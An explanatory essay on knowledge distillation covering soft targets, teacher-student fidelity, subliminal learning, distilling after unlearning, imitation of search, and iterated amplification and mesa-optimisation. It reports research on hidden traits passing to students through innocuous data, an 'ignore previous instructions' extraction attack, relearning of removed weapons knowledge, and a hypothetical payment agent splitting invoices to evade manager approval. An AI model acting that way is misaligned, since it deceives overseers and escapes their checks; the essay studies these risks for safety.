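Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Hinton and colleagues call the teacher's probabilities soft targets. A hard target gives 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class.

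Suppose the payment agent is a network that can pay an invoice, refer it to a manager or block it. It should pay invoices A and B, but A looks a little like invoices it should refer, and B looks a little like invoices it should block. The teacher's logits for pay, refer and block are 6, 3 and 0 for A, and 6, 0 and 3 for B.

| Target | Pay | Refer | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target for A or B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
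| Soft target for A, T = 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Soft target for B, T = 1 | 0.950 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| Soft target for A, T = 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Soft target for B, T = 3 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

With hard targets, the student learns only to pay both invoices. It also learns from soft targets that invoice B is about twenty times more likely to need blocking than referring. These small probabilities have little effect on training at a temperature of 1, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature to increase their effect.

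Soft targets, unlike the final answers that Yu and colleagues used, can carry a trace of a check that changed the teacher's probabilities but never its decision.

The student learns by adjusting its weights to reduce this loss:

loss = α × H(label, student at T = 1) + (1 − α) × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T)

H(p, q) = − sum over classes of p × log q

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the student's probabilities q fit the target probabilities p. The first term penalises the student for giving a low probability to the correct label, and the second for departing from the teacher. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the first term than on the second. Raising the temperature T weakens the second term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so they multiply that term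 by T² to compensate. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

Suppose a student gives invoice B a 0.950 chance of "pay" and splits the rest equally between "refer" and "block". Its label term is 0.05, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher. But at a temperature of 3, its cross-entropy with the teacher is 0.87, against 0.83 for the perfect copy. Only this cross-entropy term trains the student to rate "block" as more likely than "refer" for B.

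Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. In speech recognition, a single network classified short slices of sound with 58.9% accuracy, an ensemble of ten networks reached 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ensemble reached 60.8%.

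### Accuracy without fidelity

These results show that the students were accurate, but not that they gave the same answers as their teachers. A teacher with 67 errors and a student with 74 could be wrong about mostly different digits. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity separately from accuracy, mainly by agreement, the share of inputs on which teacher and student have the same first choice.

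The first experiment was an easy case, in which a small network learned from a network with the same architecture that had trained on 200 MNIST digits. With enough images to learn from, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of the test set.

A larger network, ResNet-56, gave a very different result on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The student again had the same design as its teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. Yet the two networks agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added synthetic photographs to the training data. As the researchers added more, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate. With few or none, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which an exact copy could not have been.

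When the teacher was an ensemble, extra data improved both the student's fidelity and accuracy. Even then, the student with the highest fidelity wasn't always the most accurate.

Agreement can also overstate how much a student has copied. Two unrelated networks that are right 95% and 75% of the time must agree on at least 70% of inputs. Stanton and colleagues trained other students on a different teacher and found that they often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement probably came from the networks being good at the same task.

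### Why the students didn't match

Small size can't be the main reason these students failed to copy their teachers, because students with the same design as their teachers failed too. Making the student bigger also had very little effect when the teacher was an ensemble. Stanton and colleagues found similar gaps between student and teacher with another network design, with a larger photograph collection and with film reviews.

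The training images, like the payment agent's first 1,000 invoices, might also have been too limited to show how the teacher would behave on other images. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of altering the images to give the student more varied examples. The best reached 86% agreement with an ensemble of five networks, but simple cropping and flipping at the same temperature reached 84.5%.

They also split the training images in half and trained the teacher on one half. Students that learned from the other half had higher fidelity than students that reused the teacher's half, but they were less accurate. A large fidelity gap between student and teacher still remained.

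The main problem was that training didn't find the best weights. When the training images were heavily altered, some students agreed with their teacher on only 60% of them. To study this more closely, the researchers used a smaller network, ResNet-20, and started some students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights.

| ResNet-20 student | Agreement with teacher | Measured on |
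|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 78.95% | Training images |
| 5,000 passes | 83.3% | Training images |
| Started 37.5% of the way to the teacher's final weights | Nearly 100% | Training images |
| Started from random weights | 77.2% | Test images |
| Started from the teacher's own initial weights | 77.1% | Test images |

Students that started 25% of the way or less toward the teacher's trained weights ended up matching the teacher poorly. A faithful copy existed, but ordinary training didn't reach it. Starting from the teacher's initial weights didn't help.

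This is a serious problem for anyone who reviews a teacher and then deploys its student. At 86% agreement, the student's top prediction differs from the teacher's on about one input in seven. The student may be just as accurate as the teacher, so an accuracy score won't reveal the difference. The exact figures apply to these image tasks, and a reviewer would have to measure agreement again for any other network.

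### More data narrows the gap

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) varied how much data the student had compared with its teacher. Distillation helped most when the student had little data. With a tenth of the teacher's CIFAR-100 images, a student trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy, while a distilled student reached 60.8%.

They found a closer link between fidelity and accuracy than Stanton and colleagues had. Across different amounts of data, the distilled students that gained the most accuracy also tended to gain the most agreement with their teachers. But agreement never reached 100%. In one set of experiments, students had up to twenty times as much data as their teachers, and their agreement on training and test images converged to a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher.

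Lanzillotta and colleagues advise caution about these high-data results because they hadn't tuned the training settings. They also found that higher temperatures made students more accurate but lowered their agreement with the teacher on training images. An engineer who chooses the temperature by accuracy alone could therefore make the student a less faithful copy.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that students can also copy traits their trainers can't see in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the 2025 study's method and largely follow it in their experiments.

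For example, the researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw away any reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then train another copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before training.

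Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The share of the student's answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although a person reading the training data would have seen only numbers.

The filter doesn't stop the effect, because the trait isn't in any word it could remove. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the replies destroys the signal. The signal therefore seems to depend on exactly what the teacher wrote and in what order. Subliminal learning also happens with code and written reasoning, which developers are more likely to use as training data than lists of numbers.

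A reviewer can miss the effect by testing only for the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers had favourite colours, and some students moved more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests can't show whether a student has learned a preference for owls or a general tendency to bring them up, because the teachers always like the animal in question.

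### Why starting weights matter

Subliminal learning is most reliable when the teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose both networks start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

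student's step = η × JᵀJΔ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply its step by Δ:

Δ · (student's step) = η × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change. If the change affects the outputs the student is matching, the step goes at least partly in the same direction. This holds even if those outputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

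A network with two weights shows how this works. Suppose the first weight controls a hidden trait, but the student is trained only to match the sum of the teacher's two weights. Both networks start with weights of 0 and 0, and training raises the teacher's first weight to 1, so the student's sum must also rise to 1. Training changes both of the student's weights equally, so they end at 0.5 and 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's sum exactly and has also gained half of the hidden change.

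Now suppose the student had started with weights of 2 and 0. To bring their sum down to 1, it lowers both by 0.5, so its first weight falls, whereas the teacher's rose. The student still matches the visible output exactly, but it hasn't copied the teacher's change.

Researchers have also shown the effect in a digit classifier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with extra "ghost" outputs that play no part in naming digits. When the teacher learns to name digits, its ghost outputs change too, because they share the network's earlier layers. The student then learns to match only the ghost outputs, on images of random noise. It never sees a digit or a label, but it becomes substantially better than chance at naming digits. The experiments confirm that the student and teacher must start with the same weights for this to happen.

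The theorem covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can make the change harder to recover over many steps. This may be why Stanton and colleagues saw no benefit from giving students the teacher's initial weights. Their teachers had been fully trained from random weights, so the teachers' weights had probably moved far from the students' starting point.

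Instructing a teacher model to love cats doesn't change its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal activity. Training a student on the numbers the teacher writes in reply gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote those numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

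This also helps predict which traits will pass to a student. Blank and colleagues tested vectors for 16 animals directly on the original models. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preferences, and students didn't acquire a preference for those animals either. The same kind of vector affects number lists differently in different models, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

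### How easily the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is an artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. A setting called rank determines the addition's size. In the wolf experiment, the share of answers containing "wolf" was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA, and only with optimizers that adjust the step size separately for each weight.

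The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Students trained with Qwen's usual prompt answered "wolf" up to 50.4% of the time with that prompt, but at most 13.1% of the time without it. Another student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% of the time with Qwen's. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but a reviewer who tests with the wrong prompt may miss the trait.

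The effect is probably not entirely a LoRA artifact. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects in OpenAI's models, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. The ghost-output experiment doesn't depend on LoRA, because it trains the student network's ordinary weights.

Other researchers have found the effect in new settings. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a student only on its own writing, scored by a judge model with a hidden preference. The student picked up the preference from the scores alone, but the researchers detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did pass between different models when the training questions covered many subjects.

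Choosing a teacher and student from different base models is therefore a sensible precaution, but not a guarantee. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing prevention methods require the trainer to know which trait to block. Inoculation prompting, for example, adds the instruction that produces the trait to the student's training examples.

### Distilling after unlearning

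Sometimes developers want the student to copy less. Unlearning methods try to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model, but they usually just suppress it, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that further training can restore the ability even in a model that had behaved exactly as its developers wanted.

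In one experiment, a small language model learned English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to be removed. Another model, called the oracle, learned only English. Two students then learned to match the oracle's outputs on text in both languages. One started as the bilingual model and the other started with random weights, and both came to match the oracle almost perfectly.

Lee and colleagues then trained both students on Korean. The student that started as the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle, even though the two students' outputs had been almost the same before this extra training. The result was similar for arithmetic, where they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division.

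Developers don't normally have an oracle, but Lee and colleagues got much of the same benefit by applying a standard unlearning method and then distilling the result into a network with random weights. The student usually kept the wanted abilities and relearned the removed one much more slowly. The method worked less well when the teacher was poor. In arithmetic, the least successful unlearning method left a teacher with 62% accuracy on the problems it was still supposed to solve, compared with 80% for the best method. The student distilled from the weaker teacher was also easier to retrain.

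The removed ability doesn't pass to the new student subliminally, probably because the student and teacher started from different weights. In that case, the theorem doesn't imply that the student will follow the teacher's hidden changes.

Training a network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned model's weights + α × β × random noise

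α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α makes the ability harder to relearn, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation that training from scratch used.

In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. The method slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. They think they repaired the model with too little data, 0.015% of the size of the original training set. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off in this test.

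Distillation can also make an instruction to withhold information harder to override. *DUET* (2026) tested this with questions about Harry Potter, where a lower score meant the model revealed less. When a model had a written instruction to withhold the information, its score rose from 4.52 to 37.62 after a user told it to ignore previous instructions. The score of a student that had learned to withhold the information without that instruction rose only from 5.98 to 7.27. These attacks used prompts, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that further training would be a harder test.

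### What decides which traits pass

A student can learn to recognise a class that is missing from its own training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to distil their digit classifier, and the student then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong. Most of these errors occurred because one parameter, the student's bias towards answering "3", was too low. When the researchers raised it, the student got only 14 wrong. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's soft targets for other digits.

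The researchers chose the size of this correction from the test results, so they needed examples of 3s to find it. Similarly, a student network that handles payments might learn something about holds from soft targets for suppliers that nearly qualified for a hold. But it could still pay every supplier on hold until somebody tested it on such cases and corrected its threshold.

The starting weights affect what the student keeps as well as what it copies. Lee and colleagues' bilingual student had already learned Korean before distillation, and training it to match the oracle didn't remove that ability. A company that distils a new payment policy into its old agent could have the same problem. The agent might follow the new policy in every test, then return to its old behaviour after unrelated training.

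The training objective determines which differences from the teacher the student has to correct. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that replacing soft targets with the teacher's first choices made distillation less useful, especially when the student had little data. A payment student trained only on the teacher's final decisions is not trained to copy the teacher's uncertainty about an invoice that the teacher paid. Soft targets include that uncertainty, but for an ordinary invoice it has little effect on the loss. Developers who care about the hold check should include held suppliers in the training data and give errors on them extra weight.

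## Training a policy to imitate search, 2016 to 2026

A student can also learn from a search program, which chooses an action by looking ahead at what might follow. Researchers often test this on games, because search programs play them very well and the rules determine who won. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo used neural networks to guide a search and beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go. The next year, two research groups published programs in which the network guided the search and was then trained on what the search found.

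### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called their version expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of games from the current position and runs more simulations of moves that have done well so far. The apprentice was a neural network that picks a move without simulating games.

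The two improve each other in a loop:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. The apprentice trains to predict those records.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice's predictions to decide which moves to try first, and the loop starts again.

Anthony and colleagues first tested the imitation step by itself. After training on 100,000 of the expert's moves, the apprentice still chose a different move from the expert in about 48% of positions. After training on three more batches, using positions from its own games, it won 87 of 162 games against the expert. Many Hex positions offer several moves of similar strength, so a network can often choose a different move from the expert and still play as well.

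The apprentice then guided the expert's search. The guided expert won 97% of its games against the original expert, compared with only 56% for a version of the original that ran twice as many simulations. After several rounds of the loop, the expert won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, when both used 10,000 simulations per move.

Later apprentices, playing without search, were stronger than earlier experts. Because the expert changes in every round, a reviewer who had examined only the first one would know little about the last apprentice.

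### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, developed the same kind of loop independently and ran it with far more computing power. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. For each position, its network gives a probability p for every move and a value v, which estimates who will win. A search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, then produces better move probabilities, π. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

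loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π × log p + c × |θ|²

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win the game and −1 if that player lost. The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to imitate the search. The third, scaled by c, keeps the weights small. The network also learns the search's errors through the second term, but the first term uses game results, which the rules of Go decide.

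After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and measured its strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The program was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 when the same network played without search.

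Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. The network was still a strong player. An earlier AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 using search. But a company that tested the full program and then released only the network, perhaps to save computing time, would be releasing a very different player from the one it tested.

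Even after training on searches from millions of games, the network alone was still far weaker than a new search. This was partly because each improvement in the network also strengthened the search it was trained to imitate.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without searching. Their teacher was Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates, and it played the move with the highest prediction.

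In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895, grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But against other programs its rating was only 2,299, compared with 2,713 for Stockfish under the time limit used to produce the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network's rating against people differs from its rating against programs. Programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and Lichess ratings for people and programs may not be comparable. People also tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on, so a rating based on games against people could hide the network's weakness in finishing won games.

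The next table compares networks with the search programs they belong to or learned from. The chess ratings come from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran and can't be compared with the Go ratings. AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same ideas.

| Program | Network alone | With search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
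| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess, value network) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero (value network) | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish, its teacher) | 412 |

### What the teacher knew and the student didn't

The chess network sometimes failed to win games it had almost won. In one game, a smaller version could force checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to checkmate in five. The longer sequence would still have won if the network had completed it, but the network had no record of its earlier moves and no plan to follow. It could keep switching from one winning sequence to another. Each extra move was another chance to make a mistake, so it occasionally drew or lost.

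Stockfish does distinguish between these moves, because it reports how many moves a forced checkmate will take when it finds one. Ruoss and colleagues converted all such reports to a 100% chance of winning, so the network's training data left out the difference. They also sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins. By their conversion formula, every advantage worth more than about 13 pawns falls into the top bin.

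The network also couldn't detect repetition, which matters because a chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. The network's input is only the current position, whose turn it is, which special moves are still legal and two move counters. When Stockfish plays, it also gets the list of earlier moves. If two games reach the same position after the same number of moves, one for the first time and the other for the third, the network has to treat them alike.

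More training can't fix this, because the right answer depends on information the network doesn't receive, so no perfect copy of the teacher is possible. The payment agent would have the same problem if its teacher could search the list of holds but its student received only the invoice. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the student networks could have matched their teachers exactly, but training didn't find the solution.

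Ruoss and colleagues added two workarounds outside the network. Before each move, ordinary code checks whether it would repeat a position for the third time, and if so sets the move's chance of winning to 50%. This blocks an immediate draw, but the agent still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one. The second workaround is for won games. If the network rates all its top five moves above 99%, the code runs Stockfish to confirm this and plays the one Stockfish prefers.

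With the second workaround, the agent uses search in some positions by calling its old teacher. This is a sensible fix, but it works only because the researchers had noticed the problem and still had the teacher. A company that retires the slow system after distilling it could not use this fix.

### How small errors build up

If a student takes an action its teacher wouldn't have taken, it may reach a situation that the teacher's demonstrations didn't cover. It is then more likely to make another mistake.

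Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with its teacher with probability ε in the situations the teacher encounters. Then:

student's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + T² × ε

The square appears because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can ruin up to T steps. Suppose a student has an error rate ε of one in 1,000, and its first mistake ruins that step and every later one. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, and the expected number of ruined steps is the sum of this chance over all T steps.

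| Steps in the task | Ruined steps if the student recovers at once | Ruined steps if it never recovers | Bound, T² × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If the student can't recover from its mistakes, the damage grows about ninetyfold when the task grows from 10 steps to 100. A score of 99.9% on the teacher's own examples is therefore weak evidence of how the student will do on a long task, unless we also know whether it can recover.

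Ross and colleagues saw the problem in two video games. In a racing game, a student learned to steer from a human driver on a track it could fall off. Recording more laps of good driving didn't help, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a bad position. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that could simulate each action exactly. The teacher always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The student sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had never seen the teacher jump from there.

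### Training on the student's own situations

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The student first learns from the teacher's recordings. It then does the task itself, and the teacher labels each situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken. The researchers add these examples to the old ones, retrain the student on all of them, and repeat. The bound becomes:

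student's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + u × T × ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in situations that the students reached during training. The new term, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always recover at a cost of 2, then for a 100-step task with an error rate of one in 1,000, the new bound allows an added cost of 0.2 plus the constant, where the old bound allowed 10. In the racing game, after 15 rounds of DAgger, the driver never fell off the track.

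This depends on mistakes being reversible. If the payment agent pays a fraudulent supplier and the money is gone, even a perfect teacher can't recover it. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

Expert iteration has this protection because the apprentice's own games supply the positions. Anthony and colleagues note that their online version, which keeps the examples from earlier rounds, becomes DAgger if the expert stops improving. In their Hex test, the three extra batches made the apprentice 120 Elo points stronger. By contrast, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned only from positions in human games.

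Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that when a student learns only from a fixed number of a teacher's recordings, the gap between its performance and the teacher's can grow in proportion to the task's length, rather than its square. This result requires a student that uses one policy for all steps, a teacher that always takes the same action in the same situation, and a loss that penalises the student for giving the teacher's action a low probability. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the student's relative performance didn't get worse as the task got longer.

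That corrects the usual account, but Foster and colleagues' main results also assume that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, which the chess network can't do without the earlier moves. They also found that the square is unavoidable in general if the teacher chooses at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

### On-policy distillation

Language models have the same difficulty, because each word a model writes becomes part of what it reads next. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a student trained on its teacher's writing can make an early mistake the teacher never makes, then drift further and further from anything it saw in training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. For each token, the penalty is:

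penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If both give it 0.5, the penalty is 0. The average penalty over text the student generates measures how much the student differs from its teacher in the situations the student reaches.

Developers now use this method widely. Fu, Huang and colleagues find it, or close variants, in public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, and the method took about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning in the Qwen3 report. The developers' own figures cover compute and performance, but they don't measure whether the student kept its teacher's checks.

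The method can also break down on long tasks, where research summarised in *On Policy Distillation* (2026) found token-by-token scoring surprisingly brittle. The method also relies on the teacher to give useful scores in situations the teacher would rarely have reached itself.

DAgger is awkward to use with language agents for other reasons. Scale AI's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* points out that consulting the teacher at every step means reprocessing the whole conversation each time. The teacher also corrects only one action at a time, which leaves developers no complete attempt to check with, for example, a software test.

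### Iterated amplification

AlphaGo Zero's progress could always be checked against the results of its games. Many tasks that people want AI to do, such as designing economic policy, have no such check and may be too complicated for one person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for these tasks.

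In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, several copies of an AI agent answer those, and the person combines their answers. The agent then trains to give the final answer without the person or the intermediate steps. In the next round, the person works with copies of this better agent and can take on harder questions. OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* compares this method with expert iteration, but notes that expert iteration strengthens an existing training signal, while iterated amplification has to build one.

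Christiano hopes this will also keep the agent aligned, meaning that it continues trying to do what its users want. The argument is that in each round, if the person and the agent are both trustworthy, the slow team they form should be too. If distillation preserves this, the next agent and the next team will also be trustworthy. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano wrote that if powerful AI systems turned out to resemble AlphaGo Zero, this might get us much of the way to an aligned AI.

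Both links have to hold in every round. The slow team can be unsafe. For example, a search that pursues a simple goal in the real world might find harmful ways to achieve it, and distilling that search would only produce an agent that does the same harm faster. The second link depends on distillation, which has often changed an agent's behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, with an algorithm in place of the person. The agent learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up questions, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions. These results show that the training can work, but the problems were too simple to test whether an agent stays trustworthy.

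Christiano and colleagues write that the procedure the agent learns "will generally not mirror the structure used in training". They see this as an advantage, since solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But a reviewer who approved how the team broke up its questions hasn't approved what the trained agent does.

### The mesa-optimisation objection

Training is a search through possible networks for one that performs well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues raised the more serious worry that the network it finds might also run a search of its own, comparing options and picking the one that best meets some objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Even if its trainers chose a safe objective, the network's own objective may be different.

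Training can't easily prevent a distilled agent from acquiring a different objective from the team it imitates, because training selects a network by its outputs. Suppose the slow team in charge of payments has the objective of paying what the company owes, but the distilled agent has acquired the objective of clearing its queue of invoices. If every invoice in training is genuine, both objectives lead to the same payments and the same training loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the right one.

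An agent that searches for ways to clear its queue would be worse than one that has only dropped a condition. A payment rule that lacks the hold check pays held suppliers but does nothing else wrong. The searching agent might discover that it can split a large invoice into small ones that don't need a manager's approval. It could competently do the wrong thing in new ways that nobody could predict by listing the checks in the original procedure.

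We don't know how often networks that imitate search also learn to search. Ruoss and colleagues compared chess networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers, because extra layers could let a network carry out more steps of an internal search. The networks solved 54.7% of chess puzzles with 2 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The improvement from 2 to 16 layers is consistent with internal search, but deeper networks can be better for many other reasons. Even if a network does search for good chess moves, its objective could be the same as its teacher's.

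### Proposed safeguards

One proposal is to have the slow team inspect the agent during training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person, assisted by copies of the current model, examines that model each time the target of its training changes. Christiano and colleagues expect the team to be modestly smarter than the model working alone, which should give it an advantage. But because the assistants are copies of the model, they may share the fault the team is looking for. The person also needs a way to examine the model's internal workings, because its answers could look fine even if it is faulty.

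AlphaGo Zero used a simpler safeguard, adopting a new player only if it beat the current one. This works in Go because winning is the whole objective. The same kind of test would not help with the payment agent, because an agent whose goal is to clear its queue could do as well on ordinary invoices as one whose goal is to pay what the company owes.

To make distillation safer, researchers have suggested training the agent on cases designed to make it fail, proving mathematically that it behaves within certain limits, and making its internal computation easier to read. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* called making distillation safe the hardest challenge of Christiano's approach. Critics doubt that an agent restricted enough for these methods to work could compete with agents trained without the restrictions. If they are right, developers in a hurry would have a strong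 reason to skip the safeguards.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Two distillation experiments from these years support the objection's premise that matching outputs doesn't determine what a network has learned. Lee and colleagues' bilingual student kept its hidden knowledge of Korean, and Kim and colleagues' model got worse at new problems after training only on correct answers, but neither student acquired a new objective.

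The work on subliminal learning gives Christiano's hope some support, because an agent that begins as a copy of its teacher might inherit more of the teacher's character than its outputs require. But the agent could also inherit a fault that nobody had noticed. In iterated amplification, the teacher is a person working with several copies of the agent, and it isn't clear that imitating their joint answer would have the same effect.

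On-policy distillation leaves the student less room to differ from its teacher, because it compares the two in situations the student reaches by itself. But if no held supplier or splittable invoice turns up during training, a student with the wrong objective will still make the same payments there as its teacher.

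## Distilling the written reasoning of language models, 2021 to 2026

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people can read this chain of thought before deciding whether to trust the model. Developers distil written reasoning for two purposes. One is to train a model to give the same answers without the reasoning, or without the instructions that guided it, which leaves a reviewer with much less to read. The other is to train a student model to write chains of thought like its teacher's. This gives a reviewer plenty to read, but the student may not reason the way its teacher did.

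### Context distillation

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had written a long prompt of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Their model behaved better when this prompt preceded each conversation, but the prompt took up space and the model had to process it every time. They therefore trained the model to behave the same way without the prompt, which worked about as well as keeping it.

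At each point in a text, the student reduces this loss:

loss = sum over next words of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability that the original model gives a word when it has the instructions, and q is the probability that the student gives the same word without them. Suppose the instructions tell the payment agent to refer any supplier on hold to a manager. For a held supplier, the original model gives "refer" a probability of 0.98 and "pay" 0.02, while the untrained student gives each 0.5. The loss is 0.60, so training raises the student's probability of "refer". For an ordinary invoice, both models give "pay" 0.98 and the loss is zero, so the student learns this instruction only from cases with held suppliers.

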